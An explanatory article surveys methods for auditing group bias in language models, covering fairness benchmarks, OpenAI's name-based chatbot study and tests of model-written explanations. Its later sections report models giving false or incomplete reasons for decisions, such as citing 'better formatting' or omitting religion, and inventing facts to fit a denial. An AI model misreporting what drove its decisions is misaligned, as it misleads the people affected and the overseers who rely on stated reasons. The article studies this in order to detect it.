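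Vladimirova and colleagues propose "Fairness Cards", on which developers would disclose their prompts, settings, groups, scoring methods and treatment of refusals. They consider the objection that biased data and training are the real causes, and reply that no one can confirm an improvement in either without comparable tests. That reply justifies better reporting, but it doesn't show that evaluation causes the failures. A model that stereotypes Muslims in stories but not in memos may have a consistent problem with stories, in which case an audit of its stories and an audit of its memos would each be accurate for the text it tested. The cards would help a reader see this. They wouldn't determine which reference or threshold to use, and a developer could still choose prompts that make its model look good.

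### Differences that are accurate or wanted

All of these methods look for differences between groups, but some differences are appropriate. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) points out that the American military draft applies to men and not to women, and that an employer who bans headwear may have to make an exception for a hijab but not for a baseball cap. The paper reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that a model could get a perfect score on 32 of them by ignoring group differences.

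Benchmarks can be divided into three types. Descriptive benchmarks test knowledge of facts, such as which groups are over-represented in an occupation. Normative benchmarks test value judgements, such as which of two insults is more harmful. Correlation benchmarks measure associations, such as the jobs a model gives to women and men, without specifying whether the output should match the world as it is or as it ought to be.

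For the first two types, Wang, Phan and colleagues wrote 16,000 multiple-choice questions. In half of them the right answer treats two groups differently, and in the other half it treats them the same. They calculate two scores:

difference awareness = correct distinctions ÷ questions that call for a distinction

contextual awareness = correct distinctions ÷ (correct distinctions + distinctions where none was called for)

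Suppose a model draws the right distinction in 600 of 1,000 questions that call for one, and wrongly draws one in 200 of 1,000 questions that don't. It scores 0.60 for difference awareness (600 ÷ 1,000) and 0.75 for contextual awareness (600 ÷ 800). A model that always treated groups alike would score zero for difference awareness.

GPT-4o and Gemma 2 9B, both from 2024, scored at least 0.95 on two established fairness benchmarks but seldom reached 0.75 on the new ones. Instructions to avoid bias usually lowered difference awareness further. Models that had correctly said women were over-represented in an occupation switched to saying that neither sex was. Using such an instruction to reduce stereotypes could therefore make a model less accurate about actual inequality.

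The factual questions are hard to dispute, but the normative ones depend on contestable views, for example on affirmative action and cultural appropriation. Wang, Phan and colleagues therefore advise users to choose the benchmarks they agree with and not to average the scores. Their argument is also of little help with stories and biographies. A model should correctly report that most nurses are women, but that fact doesn't determine how many fictional nurses should be women. The researchers wrote no correlation benchmark because they consider such tasks too underspecified to have a right answer. When a request leaves the choice open, they suggest letting the user choose, as Google Translate did by offering both "he is a doctor" and "she is a doctor" for the Turkish sentence "o bir doktor".

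## Explaining where a group difference comes from

An auditor who has ruled out chance and chosen a comparison still doesn't know what a group difference consists of or what produced it. To learn what it consists of, the auditor can have a language model read thousands of outputs and describe the difference. To look for the cause, the auditor can change one part of the prompt at a time and see which change removes the difference. Reading the reasons a model gives for its own answers is quicker, but those reasons often leave out what affected the answers.

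### What ChatGPT does with a name

Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024), in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, tested whether OpenAI's models answer users differently depending on their names. They compared groups of users rather than groups of people whom a system evaluates. ChatGPT can store a user's name and use it in later conversations, and at the time it had access to the name in about 15% of chats.

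The researchers sorted about 1.1 million real English prompts into 66 tasks, such as writing a story or debugging code. They generated new answers to the same prompts with different stored names. To protect users' privacy, they had GPT-4o compare the answers instead of reading the chats.

GPT-4o first rated the quality of GPT-4o mini's answers on nine criteria, including accuracy and clarity. The ratings did not differ significantly by gender or race, so an auditor who checked only for unequal quality would have ended the audit there.

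Stereotypes were harder to measure because the answers vary from run to run. One prompt asked for simple projects for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. If a woman gets classroom projects and a man gets engineering projects, the pair fits a stereotype. But suppose the name has no effect and every user has an even chance of either answer. A quarter of the pairs will still fit the stereotype, and another quarter will reverse it. Eloundou and colleagues therefore subtracted one from the other:

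net rate = share of pairs that fit a harmful stereotype − share that fit its reverse

With even chances, the net rate is zero. If 60% of women and 40% of men got classroom projects, it would be 0.6 × 0.6 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.20. When there are only two kinds of answer, and p is each group's chance of the first kind, the net rate is simply the difference between the groups:

p_a(1 − p_b) − (1 − p_a)p_b = p_a − p_b

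In this simple case, the net rate is a demographic parity gap with a different outcome for each prompt. The judging model identifies the outcome from the answers, so nobody has to list every possible stereotype in advance. But this makes the measurement depend on the judge. When the researchers told GPT-4o which answer went to which group, it labeled almost any difference a harmful stereotype, and often did the same after they swapped the groups. They reduced the problem by hiding which group got which answer and asking which assignment, if any, would be a harmful stereotype.

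On a random sample of chats, the net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1% for every model. The rate was highest for story-writing, where it was above 2% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest of the six models, and below 1% for the others. GPT-3.5 Turbo's story-writing rate was therefore at least 20 times its overall rate, a difference that the overall average doesn't show.

In GPT-4o mini, reverse stereotypes were only about a tenth as common as the usual kind, so chance could explain few of the stereotyped pairs. The rates were about twice as high when the name came from ChatGPT's memory of past chats as when it came from a profile the user wrote. A company that tested only one of these sources could misjudge the rates for the other.

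OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024), a summary for the general public, also reports that less than 1% of name-based differences reflected a harmful stereotype. This figure is a share of the differences between answers, whereas the 0.1% is a share of all pairs, including those with no meaningful difference.

### Searching for differences nobody listed

The net rate shows how often stereotypes occur, but not what else changes with the name. Eloundou and colleagues searched for such changes, which they call axes of difference, in four steps:

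1. GPT-4o reads seven prompts at a time, each with one answer per group, and suggests recurring differences in no more than six words.
2. It merges similar suggestions and turns each into a question, such as "Which response uses simpler language?"
3. It answers every question for every pair of answers, without knowing which group received which.
4. The researchers keep the differences that remain statistically significant after a strict correction for the number of questions.

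These are some of the differences they found in GPT-4o mini's answers to female and male names. A figure of 50% would mean no difference, and ties count as half:

| Type of chat | Difference | Share of pairs in which it described the answer to the female name |
|---|---|---|
| All chats | Simpler language | 52.1% |
| All chats | More concise | 51.3% |
| All chats | More context or additional points | 48.6% |
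| Stories | Female pronouns for the main character | 52.7% |
| Stories | More emotion in the characters | 52.1% |
| Stories | Slightly darker tone | 48.2% |

GPT-4o judged the answers to women simpler 4.2 percentage points more often than the answers to men. No user could notice this in a single conversation, and an auditor with a fixed list of stereotypes might not think to test for it. But the search can't determine whether a difference is harmful. Some women may like getting more stories about women, as OpenAI points out, and others may not.

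It is also unclear whether people would see the differences that GPT-4o saw. The researchers asked people to rate some answers to public prompts and compared their average ratings with GPT-4o's:

| What the raters judged | Correlation | Agreement on direction |
|---|---|---|
| Gender stereotypes | 0.86 | 90% |
| Stereotypes of Asian people | 0.75 | 68% |
| Stereotypes of black people | 0.67 | 74% |
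| Stereotypes of Hispanic people | 0.34 | 42% |
| Simpler language | 0.48 | 58% |
| More technical terms | 0.67 | 76% |

The gender results are the most trustworthy, although the check against human ratings used only 50 pairs of answers. The study found fewer harmful stereotypes about race than about gender, but GPT-4o may have been worse at recognizing the racial ones. A different judge might have helped. Llama 3.1 405B's ratings of Hispanic stereotypes had a correlation of 0.69 with people's ratings, twice the correlation for GPT-4o's. However, Eloundou and colleagues conclude that ratings from other companies' models did not match people's substantially better.

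GPT-4o's ratings also agreed only weakly with people's on simpler language, the largest difference in ordinary chats. In one pair of grammar corrections, GPT-4o rated the first as definitely simpler, while people slightly favored the second. The researchers call their list of differences a proof of concept, which seems right. The list is a good source of hypotheses for people to check.

The study changed only the name and looked only at the first message of each chat. Women and men may ask for different things or write in different styles, and the study could not detect any bias that these differences cause. OpenAI said in 2024 that it had added the method to its standard evaluations and would use the results to inform decisions about releasing models.

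Eloundou and colleagues also compared four models before and after reinforcement learning, a late stage of training that rewards preferred answers. When users named Melissa and Anthony asked "What is 44:4", the earlier version of GPT-4o mini told Melissa that it was a ratio of adults to infants and told Anthony that it concerned chromosomes and genetic algorithms. The finished model told both that the answer was 11. Across 19 tasks chosen partly because they showed bias, rates of harmful gender stereotypes were roughly 3 to 12 times lower in the finished models. Much of the bias must therefore come from earlier stages of training, but the comparison doesn't identify which data or which words in a prompt produce it.

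### Changing one part of the prompt

In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) examined explanations of decisions whose causes could be calculated. An ordinary statistical classifier predicted, for example, that a borrower would default. A standard method called SHAP then calculated how much each of the borrower's characteristics had raised or lowered the predicted risk, and a language model turned these numbers into an explanation the borrower could understand.

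The classifiers did not use protected attributes such as sex, race or age, so an audit of their decisions would not reveal any group difference that the language model introduced at the last step.

The researchers took 100 adverse decisions from each of four datasets, covering German borrowers, Saudi employees, Portuguese school students and American law school applicants. Five language models explained every decision under three conditions: with the person's protected attributes shown, with them hidden, and with one attribute swapped. These conditions allow five comparisons:

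| Comparison | Explanations compared | What a difference means |
|---|---|---|
| Total | Two groups, attributes shown | The groups get different explanations |
| Indirect | Two groups, attributes hidden | Other characteristics are enough to cause a difference |
| Disclosure | The same people, attributes shown or hidden | Revealing the attributes changes the text |
| Direct | The same people, one attribute true or swapped | The value of that attribute changes the text |
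| Value | People from different groups, given the same label | Other characteristics matter even when the label is the same |

For each explanation, the researchers measured whether it was accurate, which characteristics it mentioned and how positive it sounded.

The classifier had predicted that the Saudi employees would leave, and they were hypothetically denied promotion. GPT-4o mini's explanations of these denials had the clearest accuracy problem. One to five years of experience always counted in an employee's favour, yet GPT-4o mini presented it as a reason for the denial in 37 of 39 cases. About 53% of the women had that much experience, compared with 26% of the men. As a result, GPT-4o mini correctly described the effect of the most important characteristic for 37% of the women and 70% of the men.

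There was a similar gap by age. In the matched comparison, accuracy was 31% for younger employees and 68% for older ones. The age label made little difference, since accuracy for employees aged 21 to 30 fell only from 34% to 32% when the prompt described them as older. GPT-4o mini made the same mistake about anyone with a short career, which younger employees were more likely to have.

Hiding the protected attributes can't correct an error of this kind, and it sometimes made the problem worse, for reasons the study doesn't establish. GPT-4o mini occasionally replaced a fact about an employee with one more typical of promoted employees, then invented a reason to fit. It told people who had received outside job offers that they had received few, and suggested that this might show a lack of confidence in their current role. It did so in 20 of 38 cases when the attributes were hidden, but in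 only 6 when they were shown. Among women, the share of facts stated correctly fell from 95.6% to 84.2% when the attributes were hidden.

### Differences caused by the label

The protected attribute itself had more influence on what an explanation mentioned. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 explained rejections to law school applicants, it also told 38% of non-white applicants and 12% of white ones that race and gender had played no role. When the researchers relabelled the non-white applicants as white, their rate fell to 10%, so the label must have caused most of the difference.

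The disclaimer was true and was meant to reassure people about discrimination, but it took up space in an explanation limited to 250 words, leaving them with less information about their own case. Explanations with a disclaimer mentioned 10.7% of the applicant's less important characteristics, compared with 23.6% in those without one. For non-white applicants, showing race and gender reduced this percentage from 28.0% to 14.7%.

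GPT-4o mini treated students' health in a similar way. It mentioned health to 28% of the students in poor health and 2% of the others, sometimes telling students that poor health had affected the prediction, although the classifier had never used health. When the researchers relabelled healthy students as in poor health, the share of explanations that mentioned health rose from 2% to 44%.

Tone also depended on the label in most of the significant cases. On a scale from −1 to 1, GPT-4.1's explanations averaged 0.44 for girls and 0.37 for boys. Relabelling the girls as boys lowered their average to 0.36. When both groups were labelled as boys, their averages did not differ significantly. None of these explanations mentioned the student's sex, so a reader could not have told from any single explanation that the label had changed its tone.

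Ministral 14B was the one exception, writing less positively about women's loan applications even when the prompt called the applicants men (0.03, against 0.12 for applications from actual men). Women more often had an overdrawn account, which this model tended to describe harshly, but that did not explain most of the gap.

Some differences between groups are not faults. Several models mentioned university grades more often when the grades were above average, and above-average grades were more common among the women applying to law school. Van den Bulck and colleagues argue that differences arising from a person's own record can be legitimate, while those caused by the label alone generally are not. The rule is useful, but a difference can come from the record and still be an error, as with the Saudi employees.

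### How far the causes can be trusted

Van den Bulck and colleagues found 59 significant results (19 for accuracy, 34 for coverage and 6 for tone), but these are not 59 separate problems. Twenty-four of them compare the same people's explanations when the attributes were shown and when they were hidden, which doesn't by itself reveal a gap between groups. For example, Claude's disclaimers became more common for both women and men when the attributes were shown. One disclaimer could also contribute to three results, those for mentions of race, mentions of gender and the share of attributes mentioned.

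Some of the results are probably due to chance. The researchers corrected for multiple tests within roughly 800 small batches, one for each combination of comparison, dataset, model, group and type of measure. If there are no real differences, each batch has up to a 5% chance of containing a false positive, so about 40 could contain one. The study lists the mechanism behind several results as unclear, and those results deserve little weight. The findings about disclaimers and errors about experience are more convincing, because different comparisons point to the same cause and the researchers could find it in the text.

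Neither using a more expensive model nor hiding the attributes was enough on its own to eliminate significant differences between groups. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1, the two most expensive models, had no significant group differences in accuracy because they made few errors, but their coverage or tone did differ between groups. Hiding the attributes mostly removed the differences in coverage and tone, but not the cheaper models' errors. Only the two expensive models with the attributes hidden showed no significant difference between groups, and with 100 people per dataset, the study could easily have missed small differences.

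It also took the SHAP values as the truth about each decision, though earlier work gives some reason for caution. In *Fairness via Explanation Quality*, Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) tested six methods of explaining classifiers and found that some, including SHAP, could be less accurate for one group than another, especially when the classifier was complex. They imagine doctors using software that wrongly relies on the name of the hospital. If the explanations reveal this for male patients but not for female ones, the doctors will know to distrust the software only when treating men. A language model that translated those explanations perfectly would still not warn doctors about the flaw when they treat women.

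### Explanations of identical decisions

In a related study without a classifier, *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models*, Veldanda (2026) gave five models a decision fixed in advance, such as an applicant's rejection, and asked them to explain it. The 80 scenarios covered hiring, medical triage, credit and legal risk. Each had two versions that differed only in the person's name or other demographic details, giving 400 pairs of explanations across the five models.

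Veldanda compared the explanations on eight measures, including length, sentiment, reading level and the use of cautious words such as "might". The paper reports statistically significant disparities on all eight, with p-values below 10⁻⁶², but these results are almost no evidence of bias. For each pair, Veldanda took the absolute difference between the two scores and tested whether such differences tend to be above zero, so any change in wording counts towards a disparity.

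The study has no within-group baseline, so the p-values mainly show that the paired texts weren't identical. If all 400 differences are above zero, this test gives a p-value of about 10⁻⁶⁷, whether the typical difference is one word or a hundred, and the smallest published p-value is 2.7 × 10⁻⁶⁷. Using the models' least random setting, as Veldanda did, doesn't solve the problem, because swapping one white man's name for another's could also change the wording.

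The effect sizes have the same flaw. Veldanda divided the average absolute difference by its standard deviation and called a result of 0.8 or more large. If the original differences were pure noise with a normal distribution, the ratio would be

√(2/π) ÷ √(1 − 2/π) ≈ 1.32

This is higher than all eight overall values, which range from 0.46 to 0.86, and higher than the largest value for any one kind of group (1.19, for reading level and religion).

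The 25 average differences for which Veldanda kept the sign are more informative. They cover five kinds of group and five measures. Only four were significant at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce one or two. Women received explanations about 17 words longer than men's. Muslims received about 1.5 fewer distinct reasons than Christians, but that result comes from only eight scenarios.

None of the five measures differed significantly by race, so the results don't show the pattern in the paper's imagined opening example, where a black woman gets a curt rejection and a white man with the same qualifications gets a detailed one. One model, Qwen3 32B, did occasionally write fewer than ten words about one person and several paragraphs about the other. The name may not have caused this, however. Qwen3 can write out its reasoning before answering, and a long passage of reasoning could have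 used up most of the 512-token limit.

### Reasons that leave out the cause

The studies so far treat a model's explanations as text that may differ between groups. Employers and regulators are more likely to read an explanation to learn why the model made its decision, and there is good evidence that the explanation can mislead them.

In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave nine models pairs of résumés with the same qualifications but different signs of race and gender. The models could pick a candidate or decline to choose. On résumés for software engineers, Gemini 2.5 Pro declined in 99% of pairs and Llama 3.1 8B in 18%. In their justifications, models sometimes acknowledged that the candidates were equally qualified but then gave a false reason for choosing one, such as "better formatting" when the formatting was similar.

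The researchers didn't count these false reasons, so it isn't clear how common they were. No single case proves that race or gender decided the choice, because the researchers had also reworded one of the résumés. But across many pairs, when awards or memberships revealed the candidates' race and gender, the models picked white men over equally qualified candidates 14% of the time, compared with 22% to 25% for white women, black men and black women. An employer who believed the models' justifications would have checked the résumés' formatting instead of looking for this pattern.

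Miles Turpin and colleagues found the same kind of omission in 2023. According to Veldanda's summary, models answering BBQ questions often justified stereotyped answers with step-by-step reasoning that did not mention the stereotype's influence. For instance, a model that answers that a taxi driver committed a theft might cite an innocuous detail of the story but not the driver's job or ethnicity.

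Later tests have found such omissions in models' explanations of hiring decisions too. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) reports differences in interview rates of up to 15% after the researchers added realistic details, such as a description of the company. They searched the models' justifications for keywords and had another model read them. Neither method found any mention of race or gender.

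Screening the reasoning for prejudiced statements or bad logic wouldn't solve this. In *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning* (2026), three researchers labelled 257 examples of step-by-step reasoning from tests of gender bias. Openly biased statements were only one of several behaviours that accompanied biased answers. The reasoning was about equally coherent whatever kind of answer it led to, so sound logic was not a sign of an unbiased answer.

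### Testing whether a model mentions what moved it

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, turned the search for omitted reasons into an automatic procedure. A language model reads a small sample of applications and proposes factors that might affect the decision. For each factor, the software writes two versions of many applications, one that emphasizes the factor and one that removes or reduces it. The model under test then decides on both. The procedure flags a factor if it meets two conditions:

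- Changing it moves decisions significantly more in one direction than in the other.
- The model cites it as a reason in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

The first condition compares changes in opposite directions, so random changes tend to cancel out, as they do in OpenAI's net rate. The researchers applied the procedure to hiring, loans and university admissions, using seven models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4. In hiring, the race and gender effects it flagged favoured women and candidates whose applications suggested they were black, by about 3 to 5 percentage points. The procedure also found factors that earlier manual tests had not covered, such as Spanish fluency and formal writing.

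Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one version of a loan application and approved another that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion, without giving religion as a reason. In the rejection, it treated the debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem. In the approval, it decided that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. Across 2,500 applications, Claude approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but it cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where its decision changed.

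That last figure is hard to interpret because religion didn't necessarily cause every change. The published effect and p-value imply that about 350 decisions changed, roughly 220 in favour of the minority religion and 130 against. If the changes against it were random, there were probably about as many random changes in its favour, so religion would have to explain only the remaining 90 or so, about a quarter of the total. A model that cited religion only in those cases would do so about 26% of the time, still below the 30% cut-off. Claude's 12.4% is lower, so it probably did leave religion out in many cases where it mattered, though religion probably didn't matter in all of the other 87.6%.

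A model can cite a factor and still misreport how it affected the decision. Arcuschin and colleagues count a factor as cited even if the model dismisses it, for example by stating that gender was irrelevant. They also call any consistent effect on decisions a "bias", whether or not it is unfair, so someone still has to judge whether Spanish fluency, for example, is a good reason to interview a candidate for a particular job.

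Some researchers argue that written reasoning is useful for monitoring models because a model can't solve a sufficiently hard problem without it. Arcuschin and colleagues reply that even necessary reasoning may omit something that influenced the answer. Written reasoning can affect decisions. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, asking for step-by-step reasoning removed the measurable racial gap in one version of the hiring test, but the gap returned when the prompt also told the models to be highly selective.

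A model's stated reason for a choice is best treated as another output to measure. An auditor can compare the accuracy, length and tone of stated reasons between groups, and can test whether a reason is true by changing the factor given. If the stated reason for preferring one candidate is better formatting, the auditor can give both résumés the same layout and rerun the comparison. If the preference remains, formatting wasn't needed to produce it, and the auditor should look for another cause.
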